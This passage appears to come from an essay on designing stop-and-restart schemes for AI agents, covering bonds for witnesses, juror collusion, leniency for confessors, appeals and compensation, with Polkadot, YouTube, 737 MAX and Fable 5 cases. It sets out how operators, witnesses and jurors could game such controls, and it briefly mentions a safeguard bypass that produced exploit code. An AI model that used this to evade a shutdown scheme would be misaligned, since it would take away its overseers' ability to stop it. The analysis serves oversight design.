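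Penalties can deter such a coalition if they are large enough for the chance of being caught. Suppose a witness and four of seven jurors plan to share a $370,000 reward. If d is the chance that somebody exposes them, and they then return the reward and pay a total penalty of S, the plan loses money on average when

d × S > (1 − d) × 370,000

If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the total penalty has to exceed $3.33 million, or $666,000 for each of the five. At 50 percent, $74,000 each is enough. Few jurors could deposit $666,000, so raising the chance of exposure is more practical, and the conspirators themselves have the best evidence.

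### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. This gives each member a reason to confess before the others do, and it makes cartels harder to form because members cannot be sure of their partners. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which truck manufacturers coordinated their prices for years. One of them, MAN, revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the group a total of €2.93 billion, with smaller reductions for other members depending on when and how much they cooperated.

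Idowu and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the same choice, with larger benefits for earlier reports. In the example, each of the five conspirators expects $74,000. A scheme could let the first to confess keep their deposit, return their share and collect $100,000 from the other four's deposits, which are $74,000 each. Confessing would then pay more than staying silent. The scheme could make the same offer to a witness who had sold their silence to an operator.

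Leniency also deals better with operators that report themselves through friends. The scheme could take $400,000 off the $1 million penalty for an operator that reports its own agent's violation in the first hour. The operator would lose $600,000, compared with $630,000 if it used a friend, so it would have no reason to use one. The scheme would keep $600,000 for victims, slightly less than the $630,000 left after paying a friend's reward, but the operator would report under its own name. The discount should shrink every hour to encourage early reports.

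Someone could abuse these rules by organizing a conspiracy just to betray it for $100,000, so an organizer who confesses may be spared punishment but should not be paid. A juror might also invent a conspiracy to win money from honest colleagues. The scheme should require evidence that the accused took part, such as messages or a payment, and treat an unsupported confession only as a reason to investigate.

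Leniency fails if one person controls all the conspirators. Five AI jurors with the same owner have no reason to betray one another, because their owner would bear the penalty. The scheme would need to count them as one juror, which requires a reliable record of who owns each agent. Idowu and colleagues warn that developers can also escape penalties by relaunching a banned agent with slight changes. Bans and penalties should therefore apply to the owner, whatever the new agent's name or model.

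Their survey includes several older safeguards that do not depend on a confession. Some agencies rotate staff so that regulators do not grow too close to the companies they oversee. Companies bidding for public contracts may have to sign a statement that they have not consulted their competitors, which makes later prosecution easier. Jurors could similarly sign a statement for each case that they have no bets, payments or private contacts connected with it. Proving the statement false would often be easier than proving that a payment changed a juror's vote.

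Authorities also screen bids for suspicious patterns and then investigate the companies involved. A shutdown scheme could check whether certain jurors confirm one witness's triggers much more often than other jurors do. If the scheme draws jurors only after the witness files, a corrupt witness cannot choose a friendly panel and has to keep filing until one is drawn by chance, which leaves a record of rejected triggers and forfeited bonds. An unusual pattern would justify examining the jurors' payments and messages. The pattern alone should not cost jurors their deposits, because among thousands of witness-juror pairs, some will agree unusually often by luck.

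## Appeal, restart and compensation

After a stop, people must decide whether it was right, whether the agent may run again, and who pays for the losses. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Suppose a thief uses the example agent's stolen key to place unauthorized orders. The supplier was right to trigger the stop, but the agent can safely resume as soon as the operator has a new key, and the operator may owe no penalty. Or suppose the ratifiers find that the agent placed no unauthorized orders but has been paying some invoices twice. The trigger fails, but the agent needs repair before it resumes.

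A scheme that decides the appeal, restart and compensation in one verdict might keep a repaired agent idle while the parties argue about money, or restart a faulty agent because the accusation against it was mistaken.

### Polkadot's 27-day delay

Polkadot, a proof-of-stake blockchain, separates the immediate restriction on a validator from the financial penalty. Validators stake a currency called DOT, and other holders, called nominators, can back a validator with their own DOT for a share of its income. If a validator breaks the rules, the software records a slash, a penalty that takes staked DOT, but waits 27 days before applying it, according to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*. DOT holders can vote to cancel the slash during that time. A guilty validator cannot avoid the penalty by withdrawing its stake, because withdrawal takes 28 days.

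*Validator Disabling*, by Parity, which develops Polkadot's software, explains that the restriction starts at once and lasts one era, or about 24 hours. During that time, an offender can't produce blocks or start disputes, but it can still do some checking. It can also win a place in the next era while the slash is pending. Parity considered a four-hour restriction but thought it too short for an honest validator to repair its machine.

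Polkadot used to remove offenders from the next election automatically. Honest validators often fixed a small bug quickly, but their nominators had to sign up again by hand, and many were slow to do so. Attackers could also win the vacated places more easily. The software now disables at most a third of validators at once, because a larger number would probably mean the system itself had failed.

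Allowing a restart after a day, without requiring proof of repair, makes sense for Polkadot because one bad validator can do little harm. The example agent could do $1 million of damage within 20 hours of restarting. An automatic restart is therefore suitable only when nobody has confirmed the violation that triggered the shutdown.

Polkadot also planned for refunds. It used to send slashed money to a public treasury, which it said meant that faulty slashes could be reversed. Since March 2026 the money has gone to a permanent account called the Dynamic Allocation Pool. *Slashing mechanisms*, an early design paper by Cevallos, proposed limiting the reward for reporting an offense to about 10 percent of the slash, so that most of the money would still be there if voters decided to return it. A shutdown scheme that paid a witness $370,000 out of a $1 million stake would be missing more than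 a third of the money if the operator won an appeal, so it should hold the reward until the time for appeals has passed.

### Six deposits in one morning

The 27-day delay does not cover every penalty. On 30 June 2026, Polkadot's software took six deposits in one morning from two operators who had done nothing wrong. The operators were staking miners, who calculate which validators should win each day's election and submit the result with a deposit of about 221 DOT. Normally a miner gets the deposit back, and the winner earns 5 DOT. If a result scores below a fixed minimum, the software rejects it and keeps the deposit.

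The score depends mainly on how much DOT backs the least-backed validator elected. On 29 June that figure was 1,160,585 DOT. The same day, voter-approved referendum 1909 took effect and let anyone remove validators with less than 10,000 DOT of their own at stake. People removed 67 of them, which together had about 96.6 million DOT from nominators. The best possible result then fell to 666,297 DOT while the minimum was still 789,555, so no honest submission could have passed.

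The software reopened submissions roughly every 35 minutes, and honest miners kept trying. Parity's miner lost about 882 DOT in four attempts. The only other miner, an independent operator called ech0.re, lost 443.41 DOT, including fees, in two. The operator asked for the money back in a *Reimbursement Request* and received it after voters approved the request as referendum 1915.

The operator blamed a "protocol-level fault". The developers' *Staking Election Stall PostMortem* (2026) partly disagrees, arguing that the minimum score worked as intended because it kept a weaker set of validators from taking over. It argues that the mistake was passing referendum 1909 without lowering the minimum or simulating the combined effect. In both accounts the miners were honest, so voters could refund the deposit without first deciding whether the rule was bad.

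A miner's deposit is much like a witness's bond, since both belong to an outsider who submits a claim and loses money if the system rejects it. The case shows how badly automatic forfeiture can go wrong when the system is at fault. A shutdown scheme should hold a rejected witness's bond for a few weeks before keeping it, as Polkadot does with slashes. It could also check each trigger before taking a bond and refuse any that cannot succeed. Parity's developers have since made a similar change to their mining software, which no longer submits results below the minimum.

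Developers found the cause about four hours after the election began, but the vote to lower the minimum took effect nearly three days later, even on a fast track. Polkadot meanwhile kept running with its old validators. An innocent agent left idle for that long would cost its operator about $139,000, so a public vote is too slow to decide a restart, though it may be fine for a refund.

### What voters have forgiven

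Most of the earlier cases come from Kusama, a sister network of Polkadot with its own currency, KSM. Some of the decisions were by an elected council and later ones by public vote:

| Case | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kusama, July 2020 | Software bugs made validators lose their records and sign twice | Canceled |
| Kusama, motion 295 | Processor overload, which a software update fixed | Canceled |
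| Kusama, era 3995 | The validator's software crashed after several errors | Canceled |
| Kusama, December 2022 | A flood of disputes left validators half-running | Canceled |
| Kusama, era 3329 | The operator ran a test machine with copied keys | Refused |
| Polkadot, era 774 | The operator copied its keys while moving servers | No request |

Voters and councils forgave faults in the shared software, but they did not forgive operators for copying keys, which the operators could have avoided. Polkadot's *GRANDPA Equivocation and sysinfo Process Collection Results In Slashing on Kusama Network* describes a case of faulty software, and *Slashing Event in Kusama*, by the staking company P2P, describes a case of copied keys.

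The largest case was in December 2022. *Kusama Era 4543 Slashing*, a forum thread, reports about 334 slashed validators. Bifrost, a staking company, reports 155, with slashes of 21,000 KSM. Many of the machines had shut down only partly, so they did not restart on their own and the network counted them as offline. The penalty for being offline rose with the number of validators offline at the same time, so a bug affecting many of them led to much larger slashes than a single failure would have.

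The vote to cancel these slashes, *Referendum #16*, passed with 2.26 million KSM in favor and none against. It protected the validators' money, but restoring their nominators, whom the software had removed at the same time, took a second vote. Slashed validators also missed most of the reward for an unusually long era. The total reward for that era was about 13,600 KSM, compared with the usual 548.

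Reversing a stop on an AI agent could leave some of the damage in place. Suppliers might have blocked the agent, and its credentials might no longer work. If the ratifier rejects a trigger, everyone who received the stop order should also receive the reversal, and the scheme should include a check that they have acted on it.

An appeal can also come too late. In *Cancel Deferred Slash 7126*, Will, a Kusama operator, asked voters to cancel a slash that he blamed on a restart bug. The slash had appeared about a day after the fault, and he lost more time trying to learn whether the software was responsible. His first request, *Cancel Deferred Slash*, named the wrong era and timed out. He warned that the second would probably not succeed in time, and its public page lists it as "Execution Failed" without giving a reason. He had already repaid the affected nominators himself. For AI agents, a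 timely appeal should stop the countdown to the penalty, so that an operator doesn't lose its stake because the judges are slow or it made a mistake on a form.

### Does forgiveness weaken deterrence?

If operators expect penalties to be forgiven, they may take less care. Allnodes, a staking company, once asked Polkadot's voters to cancel a slash, apologized and promised it would not happen again. A commenter wondered whether voters had ever canceled a slash that was the validator's own fault, and worried about setting a precedent.

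The worry is reasonable, because a little leniency toward deliberate violations could make them profitable. Suppose a violation earns the example agent's operator $700,000, and a confirmed violation costs it a $1 million stake. If ratifiers catch every violation, the operator still loses money on average as long as ratifiers forgive fewer than 30 percent. If they catch only 80 percent, the limit falls to 12.5 percent of those they catch.

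Forgiving an operator for something it could not have prevented is different, because the penalty would not have changed its behavior. The test should be whether reasonable care would have prevented the violation. An operator that ran two copies of the purchasing agent by mistake would fail this test, while one whose cloud host restored an old copy without telling it might pass. The operator should have to show from its records that reasonable care would not have helped. Otherwise, operators will blame every violation on a software bug to avoid the penalty. Ratifiers should also publish their reasons, so that others can predict that they will not get a refund for copied keys.

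Polkadot's 2026 reforms limited the penalty to validators, who are best able to prevent an offense. *Staking Configuration Update* proposed that nominators should no longer lose money when their validator misbehaves and should be able to withdraw within two days instead of 28. *Staking Updates! Nominators no longer slashable & 2 day unbonding* confirms that the change took effect. Validators still face slashing, with the same 27-day delay, and must now stake at least 10,000 DOT of their own.

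Slashing only the validator's own stake is fairer to nominators, who cannot see how a validator manages its keys. It also puts less money at risk. In the first election after the June failure, the validator with the least backing had a total stake of about 675,000 DOT. If only 10,000 of that was its own, the largest possible slash fell by more than 98 percent. An AI operator that borrowed its stake from investors would raise the same problem. Exempting the investors would be fair only if the operator's own share were large enough to deter it.

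### Copyright notices and counter-notices

Since 1998, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act has given copyright owners something like a shutdown trigger by letting them ask an online platform to remove material without going to court. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. According to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, the claimant has 10 business days to show evidence of legal action.

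Under this rule, the accuser has to act next. It works because few accusers do. In 2025, 10,698 disputes that began with YouTube's automated matching system reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1 percent of these led to a lawsuit (TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). The wait of ten business days, usually two weeks, would be far too long for an AI agent, because it would cost the example agent's operator $672,000. But the order of steps suits AI agents too, because once the operator has replied, the witness has to act before time runs out.

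The automated system, Content ID, compares videos with files that approved copyright owners supply. TorrentFreak reports these figures for 2025:

| | Content ID | Public web form |
|---|---|---|
| Who used it | 4,454 approved owners | 295,531 people and companies |
| Share that uploaders contested | 0.51% of claims | 9.9% of removals |
| Requests that YouTube judged abusive | Not given | More than 6% |

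Uploaders disputed about 12.8 million Content ID claims and won 67 percent of these disputes. This win rate doesn't measure how many of the disputed claims were false, because an uploader also wins when the claimant drops the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days, according to an earlier YouTube report on the second half of 2023. A low dispute rate also doesn't prove that the undisputed claims were right, because uploaders may not notice a claim or may think the loss is too small to dispute.

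The figure for abuse is more useful for a scheme open to everyone. YouTube's reviewers thought that more than one in 17 web-form requests was a deliberate false claim of ownership, and they found more than ten times as much attempted abuse through the web form as through the tools with restricted access. Competitors who wanted a rival video removed were a common type of abuser. If 6 percent of triggers against AI agents were malicious, there would be about seven malicious triggers in addition to the honest witness's 109. They would cost operators some $336,000, which the scheme could bear. The real share could easily be higher, because shutting down a competitor for a day is usually worth more than removing a video.

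Under section 512(f) of the US act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim about infringement in a notice or counter-notice owes the victim's damages and legal costs. But the victim has to prove that the sender knew the claim was false. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they send a notice, but that they are protected if they sincerely believe it is unlawful, even if a court would have disagreed. A bond avoids this difficulty because the witness loses it without any proof of motive.

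Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. Platforms must consider the number of bad notices, their share of the total, how serious they were and, where possible, the sender's intention.

The word "manifestly" would matter even more for AI agents. With a 4.6 percent threshold, most triggers filed in good faith fail, so a rule that counted every rejection would suspend the people the scheme relies on. The rule should count only triggers with forged evidence, concealed interests or no evidence. Suspension can supplement a bond but not replace it, because a suspended competitor could still recruit someone else to file.

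### What it took to restart the 737 MAX and Fable 5

The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The agency let the MAX fly again in November 2020, 20 months later.

By then Boeing had rewritten the software to compare two sensors, and it could no longer keep overriding the pilots. Airlines had to install the new version, move some wiring, test the sensors, train their pilots in simulators and fly each stored aircraft once without passengers. The agency decided when the repair was good enough, and it stopped letting Boeing issue the safety certificates for newly built MAX aircraft. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, and Europe's approved the aircraft in January 2021. Compensation was handled separately, in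 a criminal settlement that same month in which Boeing agreed to pay airlines $1.77 billion and set up a $500 million fund for the families of the dead.

Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US export-control order of 12 June 2026, and they were available again in 19 days. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards.

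The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. The new classifier used for the repair also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards.

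The two sides never agreed whether the stop had been right. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code, and it maintained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". The models could resume despite the disagreement because a restart required only that the safeguards be good enough by then.

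The department that ordered the stop also employed the testers. This arrangement is efficient, and the testers knew the problem well, but a company that thinks the order was a mistake needs someone else to hear its appeal. Perez notes that the restoration was staged and depended on evidence, and that today's laws on stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect restoration. None of the forty laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey fully specifies when a system may run again.

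### Deciding when the example agent can resume

Whether to restart the agent depends on how likely it is to commit another violation, and the threshold formula gives the cutoff. Suppose a panel of seven has confirmed the stop and has a 72 percent chance of being right. If the agent has a real fault and the repair fails, it will commit a new $1 million violation on its first day after restarting. Another day's pause costs $48,000, so the agent should resume once the chance of a new violation is below 4.6 percent. The repair therefore has to be about 94 percent likely to work.

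A limited restart requires less certainty that the repair worked. If a spending cap kept the damage from a new violation to $100,000 and barely reduced the agent's income, the repair would need only a 32 percent chance of working, so a 55 percent chance would be enough. The agent could then earn back its full powers over several days, much as Anthropic's models returned to some users before others.

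The restart test has to match the fault. If the agent charged the wrong accounts, a tester could replay the disputed orders, and variations of them, on a copy of the agent with invented accounts to see whether it still makes the mistake. The operator should make the repair because it knows the system, but an independent tester should decide whether the repair worked, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. If the operator has changed nothing since a confirmed violation, there is little to test, and the agent should stay off.

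### Who pays for a false stop

Even if the scheme gives the operator the whole of the witness's $17,750 bond, $30,250 of a $48,000 false stop remains unpaid.

A larger bond could close the gap, but it would deter witnesses. With a bond of $48,000 and the reward still at $370,000, filing a trigger would pay only if the witness were at least 11.5 percent sure, so the witness who is right 8.3 percent of the time would stop filing. Raising the reward to $1 million would bring that witness back but let a guilty operator recover its whole stake through a friend.

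An insurance pool would spread the cost among operators. In the earlier example, 10,000 agent-days produce about 100 false triggers, so the unpaid part totals $3.03 million, or $303 per agent-day, which is about 0.6 percent of what the agent earns in a day. An insurer could charge less to careful operators, such as those that keep good records and have a safe shutdown plan.

The pool would need large reserves, because AI agents that share software can all be falsely triggered at once. If a faulty monitor led to 334 wrongful stops in a day, the number of validators slashed on Kusama in December 2022, the unpaid losses would be about $10.1 million. Nine of the validators slashed in that event were Bifrost's, which advertises insurance for people who stake through it.

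A flat fee on every operator would raise the same money with less administration, but careful operators would then pay for careless ones. The simplest option is to let operators bear their own losses, which gives them a good reason to answer quickly. A company with fifty agents could absorb an occasional $30,250 loss, but a small firm with one agent might not survive three such stops in a month.

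Penalties could pay for much of this before anyone charges a fee. If operators pay $1 million for each of the nine real violations and $370,000 of each penalty goes to the witness, the scheme keeps $5.67 million. That covers the $3.03 million and leaves $2.64 million for victims. Penalties fall short when there are fewer than about five confirmed violations for every 100 false triggers, which should happen if the scheme deters violations. The best arrangement is probably a fund that uses penalties first and charges operators a fee, adjusted to their record, only for the shortfall.

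Full compensation would tempt some operators to arrange their own false stops. If an agent had no work that day, a friend of the operator could file a trigger and lose $17,750, and the operator could claim $48,000, for a joint profit of $30,250. This is another reason to pay only for losses that the operator can prove. The fund could also pay only 80 percent of those losses, so that an innocent operator would still lose $400 for every hour it took to reply.

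Compensation can miss losses that go unclaimed or fall on less organized groups. The miner refunded in June 2026 did not claim the 5 DOT it would normally have earned that day. After the failed election, Polkadot's voters also approved *Era 2219 Staking Election Stall, incentive-pot redistribution*, which divided about 115,000 DOT of otherwise unpayable rewards among validators. In the discussion of the post-mortem, one reader complained that validators' losses "always seem to receive attention and compensation" while nominators' losses had led to no action. Operators would likewise be better organized than the shops that run out of stock when an agent stops. A fund could reserve a fixed share for the operator's customers and offer them a short claim form and small standard payments.

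### When a witness should get the bond back

A witness can lose a case without having done anything wrong. The clearest reason to refund the bond is a fault in the scheme, as in Polkadot's election. Another is that only the operator had the decisive document. If the account holder told the supplier it had never given permission, and the operator then produced a contract the account holder had forgotten, the supplier's accusation was reasonable given the evidence it had. A witness should also keep the bond if one panel confirms the trigger and a later panel reverses it, since an accusation that convinced the first panel was hardly reckless.

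Cevallos proposed stricter rules for Polkadot. People called fishermen could report a suspected offense without proof by putting up a deposit. They would lose all of it if the validators voted against them, which would discourage careless reports. The reward was at most ten times the deposit, so a report was worth making only if the fisherman was at least 9 percent sure. That is about twice the 4.6 percent required for the example agent.

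Refunds make false triggers cheaper, but the scheme can offset this by lowering the reward. Suppose honest witnesses get their bond back in half of the cases they lose. A rejected trigger then costs them $8,875 on average, and the reward can fall from $370,000 to about $185,000 without changing how sure they need to be before triggering a stop. A competitor that gains $10,000 from the stop and has a 2 percent chance of winning by mistake will still lose money on average if it gets a refund in less than about 21 percent of the cases it loses.

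This depends on whether ratifiers can tell the two apart. They should look at things that are hard to fake: whether the evidence was genuine, whether the witness disclosed its dealings with the operator, whether it had a competing business or a bet on the outcome, and whether it withdrew the trigger promptly after seeing the operator's reply. A prompt withdrawal should earn a partial refund either way, because each hour it saves is worth $2,000 to an innocent operator. If ratifiers are found to be refunding a quarter of proven griefers, the refund conditions should be stricter.

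### Appeals without delay

An appeal gives the losing side a second chance, but it can also buy time. A guilty operator would have reason to appeal if its agent could keep running until the decision, as would a griefer if the appeal kept an innocent agent paused.

The simplest protection against deliberate delay is to keep the panel's ruling in force during an appeal, so that neither side gains by prolonging it. If a panel of seven with a 3.3 percent error rate rejects a trigger, the chance of a real violation is only about 0.3 percent, so the agent should resume at once even if the witness appeals. If the same panel confirms a trigger, the chance is 72 percent, and the agent should stay off or run with limited powers unless the operator shows that it has repaired the fault.

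Payments can take longer. If the operator's $1 million stake stays locked and earns 5 percent a year, a month's delay adds about $4,200 in interest, which should go to the eventual winner. But the witness should get the bond back after the first confirmation, because a small supplier that had to wait months for it might accept a poor settlement.

Appeals against confirmed stops should be fast, because an innocent operator loses money every day its agent is stopped. The scheme could give the operator one appeal to a new, larger panel, which would have a day or two to decide whether the agent may run and several weeks to decide the penalty. Further appeals should require new evidence. If the panel misses its deadline, the agent could restart under a spending cap while the penalty stays on hold.

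YouTube's procedure offers another safeguard by requiring more of the claimant at each round. A claimant has 30 days to answer the first dispute and, since September 2022, only seven to answer an appeal. If the claimant doesn't respond, the claim lapses. To continue after the appeal, the claimant must submit a formal legal removal request, and after a counter-notice it must file a lawsuit. A shutdown scheme could similarly require a witness who lost before the first panel to post a second bond to appeal, and make whichever side lost the appeal pay for the larger panel.
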